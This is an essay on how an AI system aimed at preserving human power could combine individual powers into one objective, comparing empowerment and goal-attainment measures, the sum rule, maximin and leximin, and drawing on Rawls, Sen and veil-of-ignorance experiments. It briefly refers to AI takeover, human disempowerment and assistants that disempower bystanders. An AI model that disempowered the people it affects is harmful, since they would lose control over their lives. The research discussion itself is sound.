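# Maximin and leximin aggregation of human power under advanced AI

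## Measuring each person's power and combining it into one objective

Maximin ranks outcomes by how the worst-off person fares. Leximin does the same but breaks ties by comparing how the second worst-off person fares, then the third, and so on. Economists and philosophers mostly apply the two rules to income, welfare or basic goods.

Some AI safety researchers propose that an advanced AI system should preserve or raise the power of the people it affects, where a person's power means how wide a range of goals they could reliably attain. Because the system affects many people but needs a single objective, its designers need an aggregation rule, such as maximin or leximin, to turn a list of individual powers into one ranking of outcomes. Heitzig and Potham (2026) worked out the closest existing proposal in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*. Their rule is softer than maximin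 and gives the less powerful a strong but limited priority.

Only some kinds of power fit on such a list. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales distinguishes power-to, the capacity to undertake a broad range of actions, from power-over, the ability to get other people to do what they otherwise would not. Power-over need not harm anyone. For example, a basketball coach who sets the training and positions with the team's consent has power over the players but does not disempower them. Bales also describes disenfranchisement, a collective loss in which humans as a species no longer shape the course of civilisation. The measures below capture each person's power-to. They register domination only to the extent that it puts goals out of someone's reach, and they could miss disenfranchisement if each person still has a wide range of private options.

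### Why protect power instead of guessing goals

A more familiar plan for a helpful machine is to have it work out what a person wants and then help her get it. Researchers often model this as an assistance game, in which the person and the machine share a reward function that only the person knows, so the machine has to infer it from her behaviour. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) point out in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* that people may act badly by the standard of their own goals, not know their goals, or change them, and that a machine that optimises a slightly wrong reward can do direct harm. Heitzig and Potham add that a person's behaviour may be compatible with several goals, in which case more observation would not show which one she has.

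A system that tries to widen a person's options doesn't need to infer her goal. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin et al., 2020) illustrates this with a robot that operates four doors. The person wants to go through door C, but a robot that guesses her goal wrongly opens B. A robot that tries to widen her options opens both B and C. It has no reason to open A, which is too small for her, or D, which leads to the same place as C.

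The same group then ran a grid simulation in which an assistant could move blocks that were too heavy for a simulated person. When four blocks surrounded the person at the centre, an assistant that inferred her goal from two candidates, one of them correct, got her there every time, in 2.57 steps on average. Its success rate fell to 55% when neither candidate was correct, and to 50% when it treated every square as a possible goal. It usually failed by putting a block on the true goal. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no further evidence of her goal, and neither of them made progress. An assistant that instead increased the range of states she could reach succeeded every time but needed 4.8 steps. When the person was in a corner, the gap in success rates was much smaller, because goal inference still worked in at least 90% of trials.

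The argument for power is strongest when there are many possible goals or the list of candidate goals may be wrong. It is weak when someone has just said clearly what she wants, and helping her indirectly by increasing her power takes longer. An AI system that serves a large population over decades is closer to the first case, though a toy grid is weak evidence about such a system.

Some evidence comes from real users. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) trained a coding assistant to write the stretches of a program that another language model found predictable and to stop where a real decision began, leaving the choice to the programmer. In a study with 18 participants, people preferred this assistant to a strong baseline 78% of the time and accepted its suggestions 31% more often. The study measured preference, acceptance and deleted text, but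 not how many more goals people became able to achieve, and it involved one user at a time.

Theory also links options to success. Myers and colleagues prove that, over a long enough horizon, raising a person's influence on future states puts a lower bound on the reward she obtains on average. The proof assumes that she can eventually reach every state and that her possible rewards spread evenly over all states. The second assumption is strong because real people's goals cluster around food, health, company and work, and a system could add many options that have nothing to do with those goals.

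### Empowerment as channel capacity

The older of the two measures comes from research on artificial life. In *Empowerment*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) wanted a single measure of how well placed any agent is, from a bacterium to a person with money in the bank, and they took it from communication theory. They treat the world as a channel. The agent sends a signal by acting, and the signal arrives as what the agent senses some steps later.

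The definition takes four steps.

1. Fix a number of time steps, n, and list every sequence of n actions that the agent could take.
2. For each sequence a, write down the probability p(s|a) of each sensor reading s after n steps.
3. Suppose the agent picks its sequence at random with probabilities p(a). The mutual information I(A;S) is the average number of bits that the reading carries about the chosen sequence: the sum over all a and s of p(a) p(s|a) log2 [p(s|a) / p(s)].
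4. Choose the probabilities p(a) that make this number as large as possible. The maximum is the capacity of the channel, and it is the agent's n-step empowerment.

An agent whose actions make no difference to what it senses has zero empowerment. If nothing happens by chance, empowerment equals log2 of the number of futures that the agent can bring about and tell apart. A person in a hall with four unlocked doors to four different rooms has log2 4 = 2 bits. If two of the doors open into the same room, she has log2 3, or about 1.6 bits. If someone locks all the doors, she has zero bits.

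Several later authors, including Myers and colleagues, use a variant called effective empowerment. They omit the fourth step and compute the mutual information from how the person actually behaves, which makes it easier to estimate from data.

This definition doesn't refer to goals, which makes the measure universal but is also the main objection to using it for people. Klyubin and colleagues themselves give the example of an animal in a dark place that can produce a flash visible to its own eyes. Their measure counts the flash as control whether or not it is useful. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves that a similar problem can arise with AI assistants. In its example, one interface gives a person influence over a vast number of details that matter to none of her possible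 goals, while another lets her attain every goal she might hold. An assistant that maximises channel capacity can prefer the first.

### Power as goals within reach

Heitzig and Potham put goals back into the measure without assuming which one the person has. They represent a goal as the set of world states in which some condition holds. For each of many goals a person could conceivably have, the AI system estimates how likely she would be to attain it if she tried.

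A person's goal-attainment capability, C, is her discounted probability of attaining a given goal. C is 1 if the goal already holds and 0 if events have ended without it. In every other state, C is the average value of C in the next state multiplied by a discount factor γ, a number slightly below 1. With γ = 0.9, a goal that she is certain to reach in three steps has C = 0.9³, about 0.73, and a goal that she has an even chance of reaching in three steps has half that.

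The average depends on a prediction of behaviour: the person's own if she pursued that goal, other people's, and the AI system's. Someone who misunderstands her situation or makes mistakes therefore has less power than an expert with the same buttons in front of her. Individual power combines the capabilities for all goals g in the family:

I_h = log2 Σ_g C_h(g)^ζ

Here h is the person, and the exponent ζ (zeta), which must exceed 1, sets how much more a reliable goal counts than an uncertain one.

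If a person can attain each of four goals for certain and without delay, every C is 1, the sum is 4 whatever the exponent, and her power is log2 4 = 2 bits. In general, k such goals give log2 k bits, so doubling their number adds one bit. A fifth goal that she cannot reach has C = 0 and changes nothing. Short delays reduce her power only slightly. With γ = 0.99 and ζ = 2, putting all four goals one step away lowers it to 1.97 bits.

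When ζ is above 1, uncertainty about outcomes lowers a person's measured power. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, an earlier version of the proposal, compare a choice between two certain outcomes with a choice between two coin tosses. For the certain outcomes, the sum is 2 × 1^ζ = 2. The coin tosses have four possible outcomes, two for each coin, and the person can give any one of them a probability of one half, so the sum is 4 × (1/2)^ζ. With ζ = 2, that sum is 1, so the choice between certain outcomes is worth 1 bit and the choice between coin tosses is worth 0 bits. With ζ = 1, both are worth 1 bit. Channel capacity is also 1 bit in both cases, because the result reveals which of two options the person chose.

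Heitzig and Potham use a symmetry argument to justify setting the exponent ζ at exactly 2. A person who can bring about any of k outcomes has log2 k bits of power. If the k outcomes are equally likely whatever she does, chance alone determines the outcome, and it seems natural for the measure to give the mirror image, −log2 k. Only ζ = 2 does so. The argument requires a starting state that satisfies no goal, but elsewhere in the same paper they require every state to satisfy at least one goal, which keeps individual power from falling below zero. The symmetry therefore supports ζ = 2 more for its elegance than for its substance. They derive the rest of the formula for I_h from axioms, for example that unreachable goals add nothing and that power over two unconnected situations adds up. Their axioms allow several forms for C, and they say they picked the simplest.

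Increasing a person's channel capacity can lower her score on the goal-attainment measure. Suppose an assistant must decide how many options to offer someone who picks the wrong one more often as the menu grows. Channel capacity rises with every added option because it is calculated for the best possible use of the channel. Heitzig and Potham calculate that the goal-attainment measure is highest with about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1) options, where β expresses how sharply the person favours the option that serves her goal. With β = 3 and ζ = 2, that is 19 options, which give her a score of 2.4 bits. With 100 options, her score falls to 1.5 bits, while channel capacity reaches 6.6 bits.

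Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show that the measures are still related. High individual power guarantees a certain amount of channel capacity, but the reverse does not hold. In their simulations of small random environments, the two scores were correlated but agreed on the best state only about half the time. The researchers do not claim that either measure is a safe objective by itself.

A measure of attainable goals has its own weakness, because the result depends on how the goals are listed. Someone who can attain the single goal "own a car" has 0 bits. If a hundred colours of car are listed as separate goals, she has 6.6 bits, though nothing in her life has changed. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that the choice of goals invites both error and manipulation, and sketch an alternative in which every possible state of the world counts as one goal. That removes the separate list, but the result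 then depends on how finely the system's model divides the world into states.

The goal-attainment measure is the more useful of the two for comparing aggregation rules, because a bit of it always represents goals that someone could attain. From here on, "individual power" means I_h.

### From a list of powers to one ranking

An assistant can raise one person's power by lowering another's, for instance by moving an obstacle out of the first person's path and into the second's. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) study this effect, which they call bystander disempowerment, in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*. It can occur even when the assistant's designers intend no harm. An AI system that affects many people therefore needs some rule for weighing their powers against each other.

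This small example compares the rules. An AI system can follow one of three policies, and its choice affects three people. The middle column converts bits back into the number of goals each person could attain for certain.

| Policy | Individual powers (bits) | Goals within reach | Total power | Lowest power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 9, 9 | 2, 512, 512 | 19 | 1 |
| B | 2, 2, 2 | 4, 4, 4 | 6 | 2 |
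| C | 2, 3, 3 | 4, 8, 8 | 8 | 2 |

The **sum rule** ranks outcomes by total individual power. Policy A comes first with 19 bits, followed by C with 8 and B with 6. The rule is somewhat sensitive to inequality because bits are logarithmic, so going from 2 goals to 4 counts as much as going from 512 to 1,024. But the sum doesn't depend on how the bits are distributed among people.

**Maximin** ranks outcomes by the power of the least powerful person. That person has 1 bit under A and 2 bits under both B and C, so A comes last and B and C tie. The tie is awkward because moving from B to C doubles the number of goals two people can achieve and takes nothing from the third.

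**Leximin** breaks the tie between B and C. It sorts the powers in each outcome from lowest to highest and compares the lowest figures. If those are equal, it compares the second lowest, and so on until two figures differ. B and C both have a lowest power of 2, but C's second lowest is 3 and B's is 2. Leximin therefore ranks C first, B second and A last.

Both worst-off-first rules rank A last. Choosing C over A takes two people from 512 attainable goals down to 8 each so that a third can have 4 goals instead of 2. The ranking would stay the same if the two 9-bit values under A were larger, or if a million more people had 9 bits under A and 3 under C. The main dispute between these rules and their rivals is whether one person's position should carry that much weight.

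The **Pigou–Dalton principle**, which welfare economists use for income, is a stronger commitment to equality than the sum rule and a weaker one than leximin. Applied to power, it holds that a transfer from a more powerful person to a less powerful one is an improvement, provided that the giver does not end up below the receiver and nobody else's power changes. For example, moving one bit from one of the nines in policy A to the person with 1 bit gives (2, 8, 9), which the principle ranks as better. The sum rule ranks the two equally because the total is still 19. Maximin also ranks (2, 8, 9) as better, but it ranks (1, 4, 9) and (1, 5, 8) equally, even though the same kind of transfer separates them, because the lowest figure is unchanged. Leximin ranks every such transfer as an improvement.

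The principle does not rank A against C, because their totals differ and no series of transfers turns one into the other. Many rules satisfy the principle, and they differ in how much total power may be lost for a gain to the least powerful. Heitzig and Potham want power spread evenly between people, so they adopt the principle as one of their axioms for combining different people's powers. They adopt its reverse for combining one person's goals: moving capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one increases her power. This favors goals she can count on, and a guaranteed outcome therefore gives her more power than a coin toss.

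These comparisons of rules all assume that individual powers, measured in bits, are comparable between people. The sum rule requires a bit to represent the same amount of power for everyone, while maximin and leximin require only a way to tell who has more power and who has less. Heitzig and Potham designed their measure with comparability in mind. It uses the probability of attaining a goal, which runs from 0 to 1 for every person, so nobody can dominate the calculation by having feelings of unlimited intensity. This shared scale does not settle whether two people's lists of possible goals are equally detailed or equally important to them.

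## The Rawlsian case for putting the least powerful person first

The best-known argument for giving the worst-off this much weight comes from the philosopher John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Rawls argued that some losses of freedom and means are so serious that nobody could reasonably risk them for larger gains. He was writing about constitutions and economies, and he did not measure power as a range of attainable goals, but his argument may suit power better than income.

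### Choosing principles without knowing one's place

Rawls asks which principles people would agree on if nobody could tilt them in their own favour. In this imagined choice, which he calls the original position, the people choosing (the parties) are behind a veil of ignorance. They know general facts about psychology and economics, but not their own class, race, sex, talents, religion or what they want from life. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, each party acts like a trustee who tries to do as well as possible for one person. The parties feel no envy, so they care about how much that person has, not whether others have more. Maximin likewise depends on how much power the least powerful person has, not on how much more others have.

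Parties who do not know their own goals cannot choose principles by how well the principles would serve those goals. Rawls therefore gives them a list of primary goods, which are all-purpose means that people need for almost any plan of life. The list includes income, wealth, rights, liberties, opportunities, powers and the social conditions that support self-respect. Rawls uses "powers" narrowly, to mean the prerogatives that come with an office or position, such as a judge's authority to issue a ruling. Individual power, I_h, is broader and comes closer to the purpose of the whole list, because someone with more of every primary good can usually attain a wider range of goals. Neither Rawls's parties nor Heitzig and Potham's AI system know what anyone actually wants, so both look for whatever would serve many possible goals.

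Rawls argues that the parties would choose two principles. The first gives everyone the same basic liberties, including freedom of conscience, free speech and political participation. The second requires fair equality of opportunity and adds the difference principle, which permits social and economic inequalities only if they benefit the least advantaged as much as possible. Liberty comes strictly first, so no economic gain can justify giving some people fewer basic liberties. The difference principle is a maximin rule for income, wealth and the powers of office. Rawls also gives a more general version for conditions in which a society cannot yet sustain the strict priority of liberty. This version applies the same test to all the primary goods at once and is the closest his theory comes to maximin over human power.

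### When playing safe is rational

Maximin is also a rule for a single person choosing under uncertainty, who picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The veil of ignorance links this rule to the ranking of distributions, because someone who might turn out to be anyone must treat the worst-off person's life as her own worst outcome.

Rawls says that maximin "is not, in general, a suitable guide for choices under uncertainty". In his example, one gamble pays either 0 or n and another pays either 1/n or 1. Maximin favours the second however large n is, because 1/n is always more than 0. If n is 100, that means choosing a gamble that pays 0.01 or 1 over one that pays 0 or 100, which looks absurd unless the chooser needs the 0.01 to survive.

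He names three conditions that make maximin reasonable:

1. The chooser has no reliable way to estimate the probabilities.
2. She cares little about what she could gain above the minimum that maximin secures for her.
3. The other options have possible outcomes that she could not accept.

Rawls thinks that the original position meets all three conditions when the parties compare his principles with maximising average utility. They are choosing the background to every later choice in their lives, and they cannot renegotiate. He later wrote that the first condition matters little and that the argument depends mainly on the other two.

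Not everyone accepts that the parties would reason this way. The economist John Harsanyi thought they should treat every position as equally likely and maximise average utility. The philosopher Lara Buchak argues for a principle that gives more weight to worse-off positions without giving the lowest one absolute priority. Gustafsson, in *The Difference Principle Would Not Be Chosen behind the Veil of Ignorance*, argues that the parties would reject the difference principle even if they had no probabilities to use, because in some cases adopting it is clearly in nobody's individual interest. A published reply, *Principles of Collective Choice and Constraints of Fairness*, objects that his models assume that what is rational for one person is also rational for a group choosing together, which is part of what is in dispute.

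A decision to give an advanced AI system lasting influence over people's lives could meet the first and third conditions. Nobody has a record of similar cases from which to estimate how often such a system would leave some group powerless, and people who lost control might never get it back. Whether it meets the second condition depends on the numbers. In the earlier example, policy A leaves three people with 2, 512 and 512 attainable goals, and policy C leaves them with 4, 8 and 8. If a tolerable life requires four goals, only C gives everyone a tolerable life, so Rawls's reasoning favours C. If it requires ten, C leaves all three people below the line, while A puts two of them far above it. If two goals are enough, everyone's life is tolerable under A too. The three conditions therefore support maximin when the rule would keep someone above a critical level of power, and give it much less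 support otherwise.

### Why a minimum of control comes first

Rawls's ideas can be used to argue for guaranteeing everyone some control over their own life. Whatever a person turns out to want, she needs some ability to act on it. Savings are of little use to someone who cannot decide how to spend them, and a right to worship is of little use to someone who cannot leave the house. A person without control also cannot contest what others do to her by complaining effectively, voting, moving away or switching a machine off, so any correction depends on other people's goodwill. Rawls makes a similar point about politics when he argues that equal political liberties leave no passive citizens who rely on others to protect their rights.

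Lost power can be harder to regain than lost income. Someone who loses money may earn it back if they can still act, but losing the ability to act also removes the usual means of recovery. This gives each party behind the veil of ignorance a reason to choose principles that secure a minimum of power first.

Rawls argues that even people who enjoy taking risks, and would happily accept a small chance of powerlessness, have reason to secure their ability to take risks later. A keen gambler born into a repressive society, for example, might never get the chance to gamble.

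Rawls also argues from what he calls the strains of commitment. The parties must choose principles that they could sincerely uphold whatever position they end up in. A person with very few options would struggle to endorse an AI system that had taken some of them away to give more to people who already had many. Rawls also requires a society to publish its principles and to keep them simple enough for ordinary citizens to use. "Help the least powerful person first" is easily simple enough, but the formula for I_h is not, and citizens would need to understand how a system measured power to check whether it was following the rule.

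These arguments support a guaranteed minimum more strongly than they support maximin. Rawls came to accept this about his own theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's supplement *The Argument for the Difference Principle and the Four Stage Sequence* explains. Suppose a society protects basic liberties and opportunities, provides a decent minimum income, and otherwise maximises average utility. Its worst position is tolerable, so the third condition for maximin fails.

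Rawls defends the difference principle against this rival, which he calls restricted utility, by appealing to reciprocity. He considers a case in which gains for the more advantaged at first also benefit the least advantaged, but after some point come at their expense. The difference principle rules out gains past that point, while restricted utility can allow them as long as nobody drops below the minimum. Rawls predicts that the people who lose out would become resentful and withdraw from public life. He also expects endless argument about where to set the minimum, which the difference principle avoids by requiring the highest feasible minimum.

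The reciprocity argument is somewhat persuasive when applied to power, since an assistant can easily widen one person's options by narrowing another's. The practical point about the minimum also applies, because a designer who uses maximin does not have to decide how many attainable goals are enough. The prediction about resentment is weaker support. It is a conjecture about welfare states, and it might not hold for people who have a wide range of options and lose only a few of them.

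### Applying the argument to AI systems

Rawls treats political influence more strictly than maximin does. He wants political liberties to have their fair value, so that a person's chance of holding office or influencing decisions does not depend on wealth or class. Suppose that an AI system could add one bit to the least powerful person's power by giving the system's owners a decisive say in elections. Maximin over individual power would favour the change if everyone else stayed above her, but Rawls's first principle would forbid it. An AI objective faithful to Rawls would therefore treat equal political influence as a fixed constraint and apply maximin only within it. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) similarly denies that a single mathematical objective can capture justice, and it separates rights that no gain in performance can offset from matters that designers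 may trade against each other.

Rawls also compares social positions rather than named individuals. His least advantaged are a class, such as unskilled workers or people on half the median income, and he compares the prospects that come with belonging to it. One person's extraordinary misfortune therefore does not settle which economic system is best. An AI system that applied maximin to I_h would instead search for the single least powerful person, whose situation might have little to do with any institution.

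Rawls's difference principle and maximin over individual power can give priority to different people. Rawls limits the difference principle to people who take a full part in social cooperation and whose physical and mental capacities fall within the normal range. He leaves the needs of severely disabled people to separate principles of health care and assistance, whereas maximin over individual power would often put them first.

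A further difficulty is that Rawls's principles apply to the basic structure of society, by which he means the constitution, the legal system, the economy and the family. Legislators apply the difference principle when they write laws, and judges and officials then apply those laws to particular cases. An AI system that makes individual decisions looks more like an official than a legislature. *Developing a Philosophical Framework for Fair Machine Learning* (2022) criticizes researchers who borrow from Rawls on similar grounds, arguing that his principles address institutions and so cannot be the basis for ethical worries about individual actions. The paper adds that Rawls called his account an ideal theory and did not mean it to regulate present conditions.

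A possible reply is that an AI system becomes part of the basic structure once enough of social life runs through it. *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles* reports that scholars disagree about where the structure ends. Some include only institutions with legal force, which leaves out private companies, while others go by how profound an institution's influence is. On the second view, a privately owned system that screened most job applications or controlled access to credit would qualify. But Rawls leaves out religion, despite its influence, because social cooperation does not generally require it. The reply is therefore most convincing for systems that a society could no longer do without, and weak for a household robot or a coding assistant.

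Even where the reply succeeds, it applies to the whole arrangement, including who may use an AI system and who can overrule it, so it does not show that every system should pursue maximin on its own. A tax office belongs to the basic structure, but its clerks do not each redistribute income as they see fit. Rawls's theory supports AI laws that protect the least powerful more directly than it supports giving a particular machine maximin as its objective.

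### Sen's objections

The economist Amartya Sen agreed with much of Rawls's attack on utilitarianism but thought that Rawls was distributing the wrong thing. *Equality of What?* (Sen 1979) compares how several rules would treat a disabled man who gets less utility than other people from any given income. A utilitarian might give him less income than others, because the same money produces more utility elsewhere. Leximin over utility would give him more. The difference principle would give him neither more nor less on account of his disability, because it considers the goods he holds and not what he can do with them. Sen calls this focus on goods an element of "fetishism" in Rawls's theory. The problem extends beyond severe disability, since people's needs also vary with health, climate, working conditions and body size.

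Measuring utility does not solve the problem either. Sen imagines that the same man is cheerful by temperament and as happy as anyone else. Judged by utility, he would then have no claim to help, although he still could not do what others can. Sen concludes that equality should concern basic capabilities, meaning what people are able to do.

Heitzig and Potham based their measure of power partly on Sen's approach, and the measure answers much of his objection. Suppose two people receive the same software, which a sighted user can use to attain 16 goals for certain and a blind user can use to attain only 4. A comparison of their resources would rate them as equal, while the power measure gives the sighted user 4 bits and the blind user 2. The blind user's score would be no higher if he were cheerful. People with expensive tastes would not get extra help either, because the measure covers many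 possible goals and gives no special weight to the ones a person has.

The answer is only partial because Sen selects especially important capabilities as basic, whereas the power measure counts all goals alike. Being able to eat adds no more to measured power than being able to visit a particular street. Heitzig and Potham avoid a list of fundamental capabilities because such a list would be hard to compile and would require the AI system to understand what each capability means to people. Sen also points to claims that no measure of personal advantage captures. For example, a woman who does the same work as her male colleagues has a claim to equal pay even if she is no worse off than they are overall.

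Rawls accepted part of the criticism. He agreed that basic capabilities are of first importance and that any use of primary goods relies on assumptions about those capabilities. But he kept primary goods as his measure.

Sen also criticises leximin applied to utility because it ignores how much the better-off lose and how many of them lose. It prefers the distribution (3, 2) to (10, 1) just as it prefers (3, 2) to (4, 1). The earlier comparison of policies A and C shows the same insensitivity when power is measured in bits.

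Sen reports a proof that anyone who always gives the worse-off person priority in conflicts between two people must accept leximin for any number of people. The proof assumes that a rule must rank every possible distribution and that the ranking of any two depends only on the levels in those two. Applied to power, this rules out the compromise of giving a less powerful person priority over any one more powerful person but not always over a crowd. Someone who accepts the assumptions but rejects leximin must therefore deny that, even between two people, a small gain for the worse-off person always outweighs a huge loss for the other.

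### What people choose behind a veil

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel proposed using the veil of ignorance to choose principles for AI. He and his colleagues at the AI company DeepMind later tested the idea in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (Weidinger, McKee et al., 2023). They recruited 2,508 people for five online studies and analysed data from the 2,101 who passed a comprehension test.

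Each participant joined a group of four that harvested trees for a cash bonus. The other three members were bots, though in most of the studies participants believed they were people. Each player had a field, ranging from sparse to dense, and an AI assistant could add to the harvest. Participants chose between two principles for the assistant: help the players who start out most disadvantaged, or collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping those with the densest fields. Half chose before learning which field was theirs, as if behind a veil of ignorance, and the others chose afterwards.

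The table gives the veil's effect as an odds ratio. A ratio of 2 means that the odds of choosing to help the disadvantaged were twice as high behind the veil as without it.

| Study | People analysed | What was different | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 209 | Basic version | 9.3 (2.7 to 37.6) |
| 2 | 776 | Larger repeat of study 1 | 2.6 (1.5 to 4.5) |
| 3 | 707 | Real-time game with avatars | 2.2 (1.2 to 4.0) |
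| 4 | 213 | Participants knew the others were bots | 4.5 (1.4 to 16.8) |
| 5 | 196 | Bare labels, "Principle A" and "Principle B" | No significant effect |

The two large studies give the most reliable estimates, and their effects are much smaller than the first study's. In study 5, the researchers could not detect an effect of the veil on participants' choices when participants saw only bar charts of the outcomes. This suggests that the veil works partly by making people think about a principle in words.

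The researchers then gave each participant a new field at random and asked which principle they would choose for another round. The most informative responses came from people whose original choice would now cost them money. Of these, in study 2, 66% of the veil group who had chosen to help the disadvantaged kept their choice, compared with 30% of the others. Among those who had chosen the largest total harvest, only 29% of the veil group and 33% of the others did. The veil group's choices were also more stable in studies 1 and 3, but not detectably more stable in studies 4 and 5.

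The reasons participants gave fit Rawls's account better than an explanation based on risk aversion. In study 1, mentions of fairness accounted for about 51% of the variation in choices behind the veil, by a standard measure of fit, compared with 6.5% for attitudes to risk. However, participants gave their reasons after choosing and seeing the result, so some may have been justifying a choice they had made for other reasons.

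These experiments show that uncertainty about their own position makes people more willing to have an AI system help the disadvantaged, but they are weak evidence for applying maximin to power. Participants had only two options, and neither combined a guaranteed minimum with a larger total, an approach that did well in some earlier experiments on income. A preference for helping the disadvantaged in a game is also a poor guide to whether people would accept large losses of power for everyone else, because participants risked no more than a small bonus and could not permanently lose control of anything.

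### Existing proposals for maximin in AI

Nobody appears to have proposed that an AI system should maximise the power of the least powerful person. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard came close in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014). He considered averaging the utilities that all humans assign to an outcome, and then a Rawlsian alternative in which the system maximises the lowest of those utilities. He doubted that the alternative was politically realistic, because the system would act only to help the least contented people. Replacing utility with individual power would change whom the system helped. A billionaire could be the least contented person but would hardly be the least powerful. The political difficulty would remain, since everyone else would still have to accept a system that gave their gains no weight.

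Heitzig and Potham adopt an axiom that rules out both maximin and leximin. It requires a population's total score to rise whenever anyone's power rises, and to change smoothly as individual powers change. Maximin fails the first requirement because giving more power to anyone but the least powerful person doesn't change its score. Leximin fails the second because the slightest drop in the lowest power outweighs any gain for people with more power.

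## Leximin, which breaks ties by the next-worst-off person

Maximin counts only the lowest power, so it can miss gains that make no one worse off. It ranks policies B (2, 2, 2) and C (2, 3, 3) equally, so an AI system that followed it would have no reason to choose C even if C required no extra resources, and could choose B to save a trivial amount of electricity. Maximin also doesn't penalize losses that benefit no one, since it ranks (2, 9, 9) and (2, 2, 2) equally.

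Leximin is short for "lexicographic maximin", because the rule compares outcomes the way a dictionary orders words. The lowest individual power in outcome u is written u(1), the second lowest u(2), and so on. Leximin prefers the outcome with the higher value at the first rank where the two differ. In *Welfare Inequalities and Rawlsian Axiomatics*, Sen points out that maximin can violate the Pareto principle, which favours any change that helps someone and harms nobody, and that leximin cannot.

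The tie-break matters most when a choice does not affect the least powerful people. Suppose an AI system can raise two neighbours from 3 bits of power each to 5. If only these two people are counted, maximin favours the change. But if a stranger elsewhere has 1 bit whatever the system does, the outcomes become (1, 3, 3) and (1, 5, 5), and maximin ranks them equally. Leximin favours the change with or without the stranger. A system with only local effects could therefore apply leximin to just the people it affects and get the same ranking as if it had counted everyone, but under maximin, leaving people out can change the ranking.

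### The axioms behind leximin

Economists have shown that leximin is the only rule that satisfies a few general requirements. In these requirements, u and v are lists of individual powers, and u_i is person i's power in u.

- Anonymity: if u is a rearrangement of v, the two are equally good. It doesn't matter who holds which position.
- Strong Pareto: if u_i ≥ v_i for everyone and u_i > v_i for at least one person, u is better than v.
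- Independence of unaffected people: if some people have the same power in u as in v, changing that shared level does not change how u and v compare.
- Hammond equity: if v_i < u_i < u_j < v_j and nobody else's power differs, u is at least as good as v.

Hammond equity, named after the economist Peter Hammond, is a demanding condition. It resembles the Pigou–Dalton principle, but the less powerful person need not gain as much as the more powerful person loses. For example, it supports moving from (1, 9) to (1.01, 1.1), where one person loses 7.9 bits and the other gains 0.01 bits. The survey *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability* (d'Aspremont and Gevers, 2002) calls this feature controversial. It also notes that the numbers in such theorems need not measure utility and could summarise people's opportunities, so the results can apply to power.

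According to Bosmans and Ooghe's *A characterization of maximin* (2013), Hammond proved in 1976 that leximin is the only rule that satisfies anonymity, strong Pareto and Hammond equity. His theorem does not need a separate independence assumption, because Hammond equity already depends only on the two people whose power changes.

Independence matters more when the equity requirement is weaker. Bosmans and Ooghe would weaken it because Hammond equity ranks (11, 11, 1000, 1000) at least as high as (10, 100, 1000, 1000), although the Gini index and several other standard measures rate the first distribution as more unequal. In the first, the second person is much further behind the top two, and the worst-off person is barely better off. Someone who cares about equality could therefore reject Hammond equity. Bosmans and Ooghe's weaker version applies only when one person is worst off, all the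 others are level with each other, and the gap between them narrows. They state that it still leads to leximin when combined with anonymity, independence and an even weaker Pareto requirement, so an egalitarian who wants to avoid leximin may have to give up independence as well as Hammond equity.

### A proof for two people

Sen gives a short proof for two people, which shows, for example, that (2, 3) is better than (1, 9). The proof uses a third outcome, (1.5, 1.8). By Hammond equity, this outcome is at least as good as (1, 9), because the worse-off person has more and the better-off person has less but is still better off. By strong Pareto, (2, 3) is better than (1.5, 1.8), because both people have more. So (2, 3) is better than (1, 9).

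The same method works for any two outcomes u and v in which u has the higher minimum.

1. If u's higher figure is at least as large as v's, use anonymity to match the less powerful person in u with the less powerful person in v. Strong Pareto then ranks u first.
2. If v's higher figure is larger, choose an outcome z whose two levels both lie between v(1) and u(1). Hammond equity makes z at least as good as v, and strong Pareto makes u better than z.

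If the minimums are equal, strong Pareto favours the outcome whose higher figure is larger. If the higher figures are also equal, anonymity makes the outcomes equally good, so the resulting ranking is exactly leximin.

The proof also shows that it makes little difference whether Hammond equity is worded weakly or strongly. *On the construction and representation of social welfare orders* lists a stricter axiom, strong equity (2026), which requires an outcome to be better where Hammond equity requires it only to be at least as good. With two people, strong Pareto and the inserted outcome are enough to derive strong equity from Hammond equity.

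With more people, the method becomes a chain of two-person changes. The chain from policy A to policy C runs as follows:

(1, 9, 9) → (1.3, 2.5, 9) → (1.6, 2.5, 2.8) → (2, 3, 3)

In each of the first two steps, the least powerful person gains 0.3 bits and one of the others loses more than 6 bits, which counts as an improvement under Hammond equity. Everyone gains in the last step, so it is an improvement under strong Pareto. If a million people had 9 bits, the chain would need a million steps, but the least powerful person's gain could be divided into a million small parts. Giving that person priority over any one other person therefore also gives them priority over a crowd. *Equity in Two Person Situations* (Hammond, 1979) shows more generally that a standard of fairness for conflicts between two people can extend to every social choice.

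Sen thinks the move from two people to many is the least acceptable part of leximin. He finds it reasonable to favour the worse-off of two people when nobody can say how much each stands to gain or lose, but doubts that it makes sense to favour one person over everyone else in a population of a billion. He blames the requirement to ignore unaffected people, which looks harmless in any single step, but over many steps leads to a result that few would accept directly.

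### Comparing levels of power

Worst-off-first rules compare only levels of power, not the size of the differences, so they give the same ranking whether a designer measures power in bits or in the number of goals a person could attain for certain. The sum rule's ranking can change with the unit, as these two outcomes for two people show.

| Outcome | Power in bits | Total bits | Attainable goals | Total goals |
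|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 3, 3 | 6 | 8, 8 | 16 |
| E | 1, 4 | 5 | 2, 16 | 18 |

The sum rule favours D when power is measured in bits and E when it is measured in goals. Maximin and leximin favour D on both scales, because the worst-off person has 3 bits (8 goals) in D and 1 bit (2 goals) in E. They would also favour D on any other scale that kept everyone in the same order, provided that the same scale applied to every person.

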